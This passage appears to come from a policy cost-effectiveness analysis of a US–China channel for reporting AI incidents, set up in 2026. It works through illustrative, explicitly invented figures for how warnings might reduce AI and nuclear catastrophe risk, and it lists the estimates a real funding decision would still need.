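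Unofficial talks can start without waiting for a treaty, and Founders Pledge argues that they can preserve contacts and technical progress when a new government loses interest in official negotiations. If governments later want an agreement, people who already know each other may be able to act quickly. Early, inexpensive talks are therefore easier to justify than a large programme whose first benefits would come in the 2040s.

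### A US–China channel for AI incidents

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could affect nuclear risk, AI risk and the rivalry between the two countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

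The channel could therefore reduce total risk in three ways. A warning could help the other country contain a runaway AI system, or stop that country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Regular contact might also ease the rivalry a little. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for the channel on the grounds that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

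The next table illustrates each effect with invented numbers. In this example, a government sends a timely warning in 10% of dangerous incidents under severe rivalry and 40% under mild rivalry.

| Effect | Share of the risk that starts with an AI incident | Chance that a timely warning prevents the catastrophe | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer AI catastrophes | 10% | 10% | 0.015 points |
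| Fewer nuclear catastrophes | 5% | 25% | 0.009 points |
| Chance of severe rivalry falls from 50% to 49.9% | | | 0.017 points |
| All three | | | 0.041 points |

For AI under severe rivalry, the calculation is 16% × 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.016 percentage points. Under mild rivalry, it is 4% × 10% × 40% × 10%, also 0.016 points. After subtracting the cases where a nuclear catastrophe would happen anyway, the average is 0.015 points.

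A channel that works mainly between friendly governments is less useful than its average performance suggests. With these figures, the chance of a warning averages 25% across all futures. But only 16% of the incidents that would lead to an AI catastrophe would bring a warning, because four-fifths of the AI risk comes in futures with severe rivalry, where the channel is less likely to work.

If cutting AI risk by a tenth costs $1 billion, as assumed earlier, the channel is the better use of money as long as it costs less than about $44 million. That would fund it for eleven years at $4 million a year, which might be enough if most of the danger from AI comes soon, but not if the channel has to run all century. Without the effect on rivalry, the hardest of the three effects to verify, the limit falls to $26 million.

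Existing channels would lower the limit further, because some warnings would get through without the new one. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in early November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The new channel could also do harm if a false or misleading warning frightened a government into acting. If such warnings raised nuclear risk by a hundredth of its value, from 5% to 5.05%, they would add 0.043 percentage points to total risk and cancel the whole benefit.

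A real decision would need better estimates of nuclear risk, AI risk and the effect of rivalry on each, along with the following numbers about the channel.

| Missing number | What might help to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Share of AI risk that starts with an incident another country could help contain | Studies of past AI incidents |
| Share of nuclear risk that starts with an AI incident mistaken for an attack | Exercises with officials, though these can't show how often it would really happen |
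| Chance that a government learns of an incident in time | Compulsory reporting by AI companies |
| Chance that it then warns its rival, under good and bad relations | An agreed threshold and several years of use |
| Chance that a warning prevents a catastrophe | Joint drills |
| Added danger from false or misleading warnings | Drills and the history of military hotlines |
| Warnings that existing channels would carry anyway | Records of how governments use those channels |
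| Effect on rivalry | Perhaps nothing, because too many other things affect relations |
| Yearly cost | A staffing plan |
| Cost of removing a tenth of AI risk in other ways | Forecasts of what particular safety programmes would achieve |

The cost should be the easiest of these to find, but in mid-November public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

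A foundation could fund unofficial talks on what counts as a serious incident and how to report one without revealing secrets, without having to pay for the channel itself. If those talks raised the chance of a working channel by one percentage point, they would be worth about $440,000 at the same invented price for AI work. That would pay for one to four sessions at Founders Pledge's usual costs.
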